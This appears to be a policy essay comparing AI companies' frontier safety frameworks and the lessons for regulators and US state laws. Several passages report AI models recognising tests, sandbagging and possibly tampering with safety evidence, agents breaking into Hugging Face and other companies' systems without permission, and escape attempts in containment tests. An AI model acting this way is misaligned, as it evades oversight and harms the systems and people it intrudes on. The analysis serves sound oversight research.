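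Writers on AI have so far applied the theory mainly to governments. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, Crum (2025) asked whether the EU's AI Act would become the world's standard, as the EU's data protection law had in many places, or one of several approaches from which regulators selectively copy. He thought the second more likely, because the uncertainties of AI are basic and the Act is mostly procedural and open-ended. He made this forecast while officials were still working out much of the Act's implementation. The Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under official supervision, are a more direct application of the theory, since the regulator can watch what happens.

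Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend a similar design for partly different reasons. In *From Principles to Rules*, they advise governments to start with broad legal principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how developers comply, and move towards specific rules over time. They assume a version of strategic uncertainty (the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are new), but also that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, which is why they want the principles to be compulsory from the start. According to Bullock (2026), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese favours rules that oblige AI companies to reduce risks but leave the choice of measures largely to them. Such rules would cover the second of Sabel and Zeitlin's steps, but comparison and revision would need separate provisions.

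The theory's main weakness is the shortage of evidence that it works. Sabel and Zeitlin's own examples include the rules on environmental impact assessment, which one specialist called among the EU's worst-implemented environmental laws. Defenders of the rules say this criticism misses how the assessments influence decisions. In a 2012 article, Fossum accepted experimentalist governance as a useful description of policymaking in complex and diverse political systems, but critically examined its assumptions about participants and its relation to ordinary hierarchical government.

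Experimentalist governance also faces a democratic objection, that experts who compare notes in committees can end up making policy no voter has chosen. Sabel and Zeitlin answer that experts who criticise each other in public are less able to pass off their judgement as beyond dispute, but admit that this doesn't guarantee democratic results.

### Five conditions for learning

The theory and its cases suggest a checklist. An industry or a regulator can learn from differing practices if these conditions hold:

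1. There is real variation, so that companies do different things about the same danger.
2. The measures are comparable. Europe's water officials needed shared indicators before a scoreboard meant anything.
3. Someone observes the outcomes. Where disasters are rare, near misses have to stand in for them.
4. Companies disclose their results, including the bad ones, in enough detail for others to check. AcaWiki's *The Experimenting Society*, a summary of Campbell's later work, describes a society in which outsiders can audit and reanalyse official evaluations.
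5. Someone has the power to revise the common rules and to make those who lag behind follow them.

A purely voluntary system can easily supply the first condition, though the differences between company frameworks may not be large enough to matter. It lacks the second, fourth and fifth by design. No one can require two companies to run the same test, each company decides what to publish, and a company can revise its own policy but nobody else's. Companies could still agree on common tests and publish the results, but any of them could stop when the results became embarrassing, which is when they would be most useful. A disclosure law can supply the fourth condition, and California's "trust but verify" approach goes some way towards this.

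Learning from outcomes is difficult for a different reason. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that anyone's safeguards work, and this would also be true under a strict law. Compulsory incident reports would help, as they do in nuclear power, but they record only what somebody notices. Test results can also mislead, because recent models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure is then no longer an adequate remedy, since publishing a misleading result doesn't make it less misleading. Rost offers this as a hypothesis, based on one person's ratings of six arrangements, and can't separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. If the hypothesis is right, regulators will need to know how far to trust a test before they compare companies'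 scores on it.

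## Whether differences between company frameworks tell regulators anything

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that companies share a general approach but differ in how they define risk tiers, how often they test, how much margin they leave between a test result and the danger, and what they will do when a limit is reached. For example, some provide for deleting a model's weights, while others would only pause development.

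### Five frameworks side by side

The versions in the table have different dates because the companies revise on their own schedules. Anthropic's policy is from July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is version 3.1, from April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is from 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. For Meta and xAI, the table uses the versions that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared with the EU's Code of Practice, though both companies have since issued newer ones.

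| Company and version | Severe risks covered | What the threshold describes | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | How much a model helps people build weapons, what damage it could do, or how far it speeds up research | Planned safeguards and a published account of the risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | "High" or "Critical" ability in each area | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
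| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated research; misaligned AI | "Critical" levels of ability, with lower "tracked" levels in some areas | Assessment and safeguards in proportion to the danger |
| Meta, July 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | How far a model would help someone carry out a listed catastrophe | High: no release. Critical: development stops |
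| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | How the finished system behaves on set tests | No release until the system scores within the limit |

Companies disagree even about which dangers to list. OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's list has none. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in 2025, the year OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring use (Fortune, 2025).

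Companies that name the same danger often measure it against different baselines. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice make a known biological weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the test was whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so the baseline changed as rivals released models. If a rival's model already offered the same help, Meta's model would not meet the test, so the top threshold would become harder to reach as other companies' models became more dangerous.

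Anthropic and OpenAI set very different thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic's is met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. In its example, a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective compute, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level is to achieve a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. By Anthropic's arithmetic, a whole year at that pace would bring an increase of about 59,000-fold. A company could therefore be well past Anthropic's threshold and still far short of OpenAI's, so a regulator can't rank companies by which of them has announced a crossing.

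xAI's thresholds measured something else again. In August 2025 its limit for dangerous weapons knowledge was that the system should answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions. This tests the model together with its filters and refusals, so a very capable model with good filters would pass and a weak one without filters might fail. Anthropic and OpenAI try to measure what the model could do if someone got past those protections. xAI's limit has the advantage that anyone with the questions could check it.

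Companies also test at different times. Besides its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes different precautions for research, use inside the company and public release. Both companies let their own leaders decide whether to go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose. At OpenAI, leadership decides after an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations.

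Four of the five companies let a rival's conduct affect their own rules:

- Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. Without such evidence, it may still delay but hasn't promised to.
- OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly. Fortune reported that this could extend to a model that OpenAI itself rated a critical risk. OpenAI had previously promised not to release anything above medium risk.
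- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) warned that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.
- Meta got a similar effect from the word "uniquely".

If one company released a powerful model with poor safeguards, several others could relax their own rules in response, so a regulator can't treat the companies as independent tests of different rules.

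### What the comparative studies counted

In the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements*, METR counted how many of twelve frameworks contained each of several standard parts. All twelve had some arrangement for accountability. Nine covered the timing or frequency of tests, eight set conditions for halting, and seven addressed elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. The count for elicitation is the most worrying, because a test that fails to draw out those abilities can make a dangerous model look safe.

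These counts show which ideas have spread, but a vague sentence counts as much as a detailed procedure on the same subject. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, six researchers at SaferAI try to correct for this by scoring the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They based the criteria on risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

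The researchers then scored a hypothetical company that adopted the leading practice of its peers on every criterion. It would get 54%, three times the median, which puts the median at about 18%. This is the best evidence that the differences between frameworks are large enough to be useful. A regulator could raise most companies' scores substantially by asking only for what at least one competitor has already put in writing.

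The other 46 points are for practices that no company has fully adopted, so comparing companies can't show whether those practices are workable. The score also depends on how SaferAI's researchers weighted the criteria, and it rates a company's written framework rather than how the company carries it out.

A company can improve its safety framework while doing worse overall. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute noted that xAI's framework had become fuller, but xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. The index covers much more than frameworks, so a regulator who had read only the frameworks would have got the wrong idea of how xAI was doing.

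A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cited a study of whether companies had kept their earlier voluntary promises. Companies had done best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights. It also found that many frameworks do not connect the abilities they list to real-world harm. A regulator would need that connection to tell whether one company's threshold is safer than another's.

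### Who reports the results

Regulators get most test results from the companies that ran the tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) is a rare outside assessment. Anthropic had shared a private version of its August report and extensive other data with METR. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

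Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. The company said it had based the decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models, according to the filing as quoted in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). One day earlier, the safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had placed that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the safety report covered one model and the filing covered the company's research as a whole. But a regulator who had seen only the safety report would have missed the more important news that the company had met its threshold.

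Anthropic allowed this review and kept the right to remove non-public information from it, though METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. Other developers have no general duty to allow outside review. Reported problems are therefore likely to come disproportionately from companies that test thoroughly and let outsiders review their work, and a simple ranking by reported problems would penalise those companies for doing so.

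### Thirty-six firm-years without a catastrophe

Regulators would most like to compare outcomes, and here the arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose that twelve companies each run a framework for three years and none of them causes a catastrophe. That is 36 firm-years. (The real figure is lower, because more than half of the companies announced their frameworks in 2025.)

If every company has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in any one year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of a clean record over 36 company-years is (1 − *p*)³⁶. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.08, which is the highest yearly risk per company consistent with the record at 95% confidence.

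Three years without a catastrophe are compatible with an 8% yearly risk at each of the twelve companies, which would mean a 63% chance each year of at least one catastrophe. They are also compatible with a risk a thousand times smaller. Lowering the upper limit on yearly risk to 1% per company would take about 25 years without a catastrophe at any of the twelve, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 250.

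Comparing frameworks is harder still because it splits the sample. If six companies have strict frameworks and six have lax ones, each group contributes 18 firm-years, and the upper limit for each rises to about 15%. Even if strict frameworks halve the yearly risk, from 1% to 0.5%, there is a 76% chance that neither group has a catastrophe in the three years, in which case the regulator sees no difference between them.

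These figures rest on generous assumptions. Companies react to one another and often revise their frameworks, so the years are not independent. Models also improve quickly, so a quiet 2024 is poor evidence about 2027.

Near misses happen more often than accidents, so they would give a regulator more to count. OpenAI had one in July 2026, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. But a company that monitors its models closely will notice more near misses, so a high count could reflect either greater danger or better monitoring.

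### What a regulator can still learn

The differences can still be useful. A regulator may need only one company's experience to learn whether something can be done, what it costs or whether people understand the rule.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have treated theft by insiders differently. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article in the newsletter Frontier Risk, reports that the company raised its security standard for misuse risks in April 2026. The new standard starts from Security Level 2 on a scale devised by RAND, an American research institute, and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that large numbers of people were less likely to get dangerous help from a stolen model than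 through a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards.

A regulator could learn something from this difference without waiting for a theft. It could ask Google how much the insider controls cost and whether they slow research, and ask Anthropic for the evidence behind its reasoning. It would also have to check that the two companies define "insider" the same way.

The cost of a safety measure is often the easiest thing for regulators to learn. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI introduced new monitoring that takes about 20% extra computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A lawmaker who is considering a similar requirement now has a rough estimate of its cost. A published figure from a second company would make that estimate much better, since OpenAI may have found an expensive way to do the monitoring.

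Companies also find out which rules are unclear. After version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic had to explain that doubling the rate of progress meant AI capabilities improving twice as fast, not researchers becoming twice as productive. In July 2026 it revised the definition again and admitted that the threshold had been hard to put into practice. A statute that used the original wording would have had the same ambiguity.

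Comparing company frameworks can't show regulators which one would prevent a catastrophe. To judge that, they have to rely on tests of individual safeguards, experience with similar hazards in other industries, and the quality of each company's argument for its own approach.

### Whether agreement is evidence

Some people would say that the similarities between frameworks matter more than the differences. Meta has released the weights of many of its models and Anthropic keeps its own secret, yet both test their models for chemical and biological weapons risks and tie the results to limits on release. If companies with such different businesses settle on the same basic arrangement, that agreement may be the most useful thing for regulators to learn, and lawmakers can require the arrangement without much fear that it is unworkable. State legislation in the US fits this view. *Toward a Federal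 Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, found that modest state bills mirroring industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed.

Agreement among the twelve frameworks is much weaker evidence than it would be if the companies had written them independently. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and the Seoul commitments then set out what signatories' frameworks should contain. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 links to Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, to METR's work and to technical reports from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

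Some of the agreement between frameworks now comes from the law. xAI (2025) stated that its December framework complied with California's statute, and the xAI (2026) version follows the safety chapter of the EU's code. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. It has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, a year after the company removed persuasion from its main framework. The EU's code names manipulation among the risks that companies must address, which is probably why it came back, and OpenAI need not have learned anything new about persuasion. Regulators who count how many companies cover manipulation will therefore partly be measuring compliance with their own requirements.

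Agreement between company frameworks carries some weight when it costs the companies something. Any company can copy a heading, but one that copies an expensive safeguard has at least judged that it can afford it. Agreement that saves companies money deserves more suspicion. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all made their commitments depend on their rivals, each in different words. This is good evidence of how competition affects safety promises, but it does little to show that the promises should depend on what rivals do.

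## What running the frameworks has shown about thresholds, evaluations and safeguards

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the best-documented case of a company acting on its own framework. The case also exposed a problem with capability thresholds, because Anthropic never established whether the model had crossed one.

### Why one red line is not enough

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), uncertainty about a model's risk was enough to trigger the safeguards. Nine months after Anthropic applied them, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence of a high risk that its models would help novices make biological weapons.

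Showing that a risk is low and showing that it is high take different evidence, and a company can fail at both. Suppose a regulator calls a model dangerous if it at least doubles a novice's chance of making a weapon, and the best tests show only that the model multiplies that chance by somewhere between one and three. The developer can't claim to be below the line, since the true figure may be three. Nobody else can prove that the model is above it, since the true figure may be one. (The numbers are invented, but Anthropic described being in this position.)

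A red line works only if people can agree when a model has crossed it. METR assumed they could when it advised in 2023 that a company continuing past its limits should warn the authorities. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would reach early enough to avoid causing serious risk, but late enough that urgent appeals to governments would have a realistic chance of success.

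A legislator therefore has two possible triggers for each danger. A rule can apply when the developer can no longer show that the risk is low, but some of the protection it requires will turn out to be unnecessary. That was tolerable for ASL-3 because the filters and security controls were a manageable burden for Anthropic. A pause lasting months is much harder to justify on the same evidence, and Karnofsky expects that most people would see a company that paused alone at that stage as crying wolf. Or a rule can wait for good evidence that the risk is high, which avoids false alarms but may come too late. A law could use both triggers, requiring manageable safeguards as soon as there is real doubt that the risk is low and the most burdensome measures only on stronger evidence.

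How long a company stays unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on the danger. In August 2026 OpenAI thought that Astra, its next flagship model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. By 1 September it had decided that Astra had, the first of its models to be placed at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This was probably easier to settle than whether a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, because testers can let a model attack a practice network and see whether it gets in, but they can't ask a novice to build the weapon.

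Automated AI research has been harder to judge. In 2025 Anthropic could rule out that a model had crossed its research thresholds by showing that it could not do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it found that confidently ruling out the lower of its two research thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it wanted. It still concluded that the model had not crossed that threshold. But it had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one anyway. Such a duty is useful to rule-makers because it applies even when people disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

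Version 3.0 replaced both research thresholds with one based on the pace of progress, and there was soon doubt about this one too. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said its leading indicators suggested an acceleration of less than a factor of two, which was the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, according to Zinner, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. Measurements of the pace of AI progress are probably not accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

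In a stock market filing on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. The 2 November version, quoted in Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), added that it had noticed one late before and that it might be about to meet its threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold.

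Basing that decision on expectations avoids waiting for late evidence, but it makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic had redacted some of the forecasts that METR saw, and the filing did not identify the future models or the amount of acceleration expected from them. A regulator that wants early triggers will need access to the forecasts behind them.

### Tests that models outgrow

The most precise provisions of Anthropic's first policy, including the three-month testing interval and the sixfold margin, lasted thirteen months. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Some tests also left out basic ways to draw out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that none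 of these lapses created more than minimal risk.

Anthropic changed its testing rules in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the three-month interval between tests had pushed staff to test often when they should have been improving the tests, so the company extended it to six months. It dropped the sixfold margin because the science could not yet support a precise figure. It also replaced its list of specified tests with a requirement to argue that the model was far enough from the threshold, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

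Anthropic also demoted its threshold for models that can copy themselves and keep running unaided. This threshold had the clearest pass mark in the 2023 policy, but Anthropic decided that these abilities, at the level it had first chosen, did not justify ASL-3 safeguards, so reaching that level would only prompt more tests. If a legislature had copied these provisions into a statute in 2023, companies would have had to keep meeting them after Anthropic had dropped them.

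Models can also make tests less reliable by recognising them. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models might notice they were being tested more often, and be better at acting covertly, than the company believed. The report also discusses sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model. For companies whose models can automate research, Anthropic recommends that analysts seriously consider whether AI systems have tampered with the evidence, because those systems may be doing much of the safety analysis.

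OpenAI partly addresses this problem by measuring how easily a monitor can catch a model misbehaving. A model that writes out its plan to cheat while reasoning is easier to catch than one that leaves the plan out, so OpenAI tests for this during training and before release. This can show how far to trust the monitor, but a high test score from a model that hides its reasoning is still hard to interpret.

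The people running the tests can also have reasons not to declare a threshold crossed. Karnofsky felt pressure not to declare that a higher threshold had been crossed, because he thought that if Anthropic slowed down alone, it would badly damage the company and do the public little good. Williams and Freund agree that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it.

OpenAI's case shows that a company will sometimes declare a threshold crossed even when that triggers demanding requirements. It placed Astra at the Critical level, which requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. But OpenAI thought it could build the safeguards, whereas Karnofsky saw no realistic way for Anthropic to meet its own higher standards in time. This evidence suggests that developers are more likely to report honestly whether they have crossed a threshold when they can survive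 the consequences.

One way to reduce the pressure is to soften the consequences, as Anthropic did. Karnofsky believes this will make candid reports easier. Another is for a legislature to keep the consequences and give the decision to someone with less to lose. The legislature would then need to know who does the testing inside a company, which can be difficult to find out. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

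### Stopping misuse and stopping theft

Filters against biological misuse have the best record of any safeguard in the frameworks. Anthropic had already said that its policy pushed it to build better filters, and Karnofsky explains why research alone was not enough.

Much of the work was coordination. Engineers had to build the filters into the live product and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide who should be exempt, and make sure partner companies offering Claude ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a public goal that the leadership supported, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved.

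Anthropic's published report on why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard also helped. When staff later proposed loosening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. A law that requires filters might therefore be more effective if it also required companies to explain publicly how the filters work and when they change. However, Karnofsky is unsure whether this degree of protection was worth the effort, and the evidence that the protection works comes mostly from Anthropic.

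Security against theft has gone less well. Karnofsky credits the policy with building up Anthropic's security capacity and with the limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which he considers a reasonable bet. But staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard meant. Some thought it required the company to stop its own skilled employees from stealing a model they were authorised to use, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover sophisticated insiders, whom the policy eventually excluded, and he believes Anthropic probably met this lower standard even without the data limits. He also worries that the focus on model weights drew attention away from routine security work.

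The next standard was protection against theft by states, roughly Security Level 4 on RAND's scale. In May 2025 Anthropic required at least this for models that could dramatically speed up AI research, and wrote that its safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning. Nine months later it moved protection against states from its requirements to its recommendations for the whole industry. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights that well by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

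Anthropic concluded that it could not both keep building models at the pace it wanted and protect them from state attackers. It did not pause to test how much security the extra time would allow. A government that imposed the same delay on every developer would face a different trade-off, because no company would fall behind its domestic rivals by complying.

### What version 3.0 dropped and added

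Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 as a result of these difficulties. It dropped the implied promise to pause and its series of increasingly high safety levels, and now specifies safeguards only for the next level of capability. Williams and Freund note that it also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, along with its references to cyber operations, without explaining why.

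It added three things:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, many with target dates. Anthropic reports on whether it meets them but doesn't treat them as hard commitments.
- Risk Reports, in which the company has promised to acknowledge significant risks even where rivals' models make its own contribution relatively small.
- External review. If a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and Anthropic has redacted it significantly, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review and approve the choice of reviewer.

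Karnofsky defends the change by arguing that the old policy used one set of rules for three purposes. It described what would make AI safe worldwide, it served as a public assessment of risk, and it was supposed to make Anthropic's staff work urgently on safeguards. To motivate people, a goal has to be ambitious but possible. But Anthropic had based its ASL-4 goals on what would keep the risk low, whether or not one company could achieve them, so staff had to choose between long shots and gradual improvements that would not meet the standard.

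He also doubts that the threat of a pause made people act. In his experience, they acted because everyone knew that the company had publicly declared a goal, and that missing it would embarrass the leadership and count against the staff responsible. He admits that this may not be enough. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish roadmaps and reports but can't ensure that they are good, and he is relying on outsiders to compare what different companies publish.

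The roadmap has one early success. In February Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and expressed only moderate confidence. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic assessed the result itself, and matching the bounty participants does not show that the filters would stop a state. Still, the goal was specific enough to show whether Anthropic had met it.

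The first outside review was also useful. METR objected that the public report understated the acceleration, an error that no reader of the public version could have corrected. But the review was slow. METR published it on 5 November, about models that Anthropic had on 15 July, and five days later the company declared the threshold met on other grounds.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and they preferred an open retreat to a promise that the company would break or explain away. Their main remaining worry is that some of the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's could cite its retreat as a reason to weaken their own, without publishing anything like a Risk Report in exchange. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better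 safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, and Williams and Freund would like other companies to make the same promise.

So far there is little sign of the feared retreat. By the summer of 2026 several frameworks had become longer, and OpenAI was tightening its rules. But legal deadlines and OpenAI's security failures probably explain most of this, so it is weak evidence that version 3.0 did no harm.

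### The dangers before release

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached the internet and entered real companies' systems without permission. In these cases the harm came from models acting during the developers' own work, not from customers misusing released products.

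The frameworks did address this period. From the start Anthropic tested models during training, and it required strong security before it trained an ASL-3 model. By 2025 its deployment rules covered employees as well as customers. But the incidents involved models getting out, and the security rules mainly addressed thieves breaking into the company's systems. The policy was especially weak on cyberattack abilities. In 2025 Anthropic listed them as needing more study but set no threshold or required safeguard for them, and in 2026 it removed the references to them.

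Version 3.0 extended Risk Reports to some models that only Anthropic's staff use, including any deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic decides between reports that such a model qualifies, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This reporting tells the public about a danger but does little to contain a model during a test. Nathan Calvin sees a similar gap in the separate compliance framework that Anthropic wrote to satisfy regulators. He objects, in a list of complaints discussed in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that the framework contains no binding provisions on internal use.

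OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and in July the company had not placed any model at that level. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running without OpenAI's monitoring. Constantin reports that the company's chief scientist attributed this to OpenAI having underestimated what the model could do. This shows a circular problem in if-then commitments, because a company tests a model to find out whether it needs strong safeguards, but a dangerous model needs those safeguards during the tests. The sensible rule is to contain and monitor a new model as if it were dangerous until the tests are finished.

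People disagree about what the incidents revealed. According to Calvin, Anthropic wrote to Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from this. If misconfiguration fully explains the incidents, inspecting test environments might be enough. If the models' goals were also at fault, developers need evidence about how a model behaves before they give it access to anything valuable.

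OpenAI changed its rules on both counts. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023 despite the 2025 revision. Its new monitoring checks every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI made this monitoring compulsory during reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for every model at least as capable as its earlier Sol model. It also suspended some of that training for about two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

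By 18 November OpenAI had a fuller system:

- A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release.
- Frontier models train without live internet access, inside isolated environments on computer clusters that are cut off from the internet.
- Teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break out of those environments, so that staff can find the weaknesses first.
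- Monitors cover all internal use in which models operate tools.
- Staff write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

OpenAI relies most on containment during training, when it knows least about a model's behaviour, and more on the model's good behaviour after release. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases, and it has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Most of these measures are too new for anyone to know how well they work. OpenAI described them in a blog post, and a company can usually change its practices with fewer formal steps than a framework requires.

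Anthropic changed its practice more than its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, before the disclosures, and Zinner found no later version on the company's policy page in mid-November. But the August Risk Report covers how models are isolated and monitored during training and testing. According to Infobae, Anthropic told investors in its 2 November filing that it did not expect to be able to let Claude build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision, and that it was considering a policy update to keep people in charge of that work.

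At the end of November, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training begins. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, set up restricted computing clusters to make theft harder, and fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay. The number of fixes suggests Karnofsky was right to worry about routine security, although Amodei considered it typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry.

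Anthropic slowed down nine months after it gave up its implied promise to do so. Karnofsky can fairly point out that a company doesn't need a binding rule to be cautious. But outsiders could not have counted on this delay, and nobody could have enforced it. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic's delay shows that a company may be willing to wait six weeks, but not how any company would act if safety required a year.

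### Workable, unworkable and untested elements

Workable, on the evidence so far:

- filters against biological misuse, with staff to maintain them and a public account of how they work;
- affordable safeguards that apply as soon as a developer can no longer show that the risk is low;
- risk reports that an outside reviewer can check against the private version.

Not workable in the form that companies tried:

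- a single capability threshold that commits one company to pause;
- testing intervals and safety margins fixed years ahead;
- protection against theft by states while a company keeps developing at full speed;
- a release decision as the main checkpoint.

Untested:

- the containment rules that OpenAI adopted after July;
- thresholds that a company declares crossed because of its forecasts;
- non-binding roadmap goals that would seriously delay a product;
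- a pause or state-proof security that the law requires of every developer at once.

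## What California, New York and Illinois took from company frameworks

Most of what companies learned from running their frameworks came too late for the first American laws. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, four months after Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards and more than nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Legislators could read what the companies had promised but had little evidence of how the promises worked in practice.

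### The stricter bill that failed

State senator Scott Wiener had introduced a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing, compares it with his later bill, which Newsom signed 18 days after the hearing. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, developers would have needed a safety protocol that included security measures and a way to shut down the whole system. Before release, they would have had to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, and they could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk.

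SB 1047 would also have required developers to hire an independent auditor. A new state board would have set auditing standards and updated the rules on which models the law covered, and the attorney general could have asked for unredacted records. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a model the law covered. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

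Some of the bill's requirements resembled company practice, since Anthropic already had a written policy, tests and conditions for release. The state board and the compulsory auditor were new. CSIS describes the shutdown duty as one of the bill's most controversial provisions, and none of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes it.

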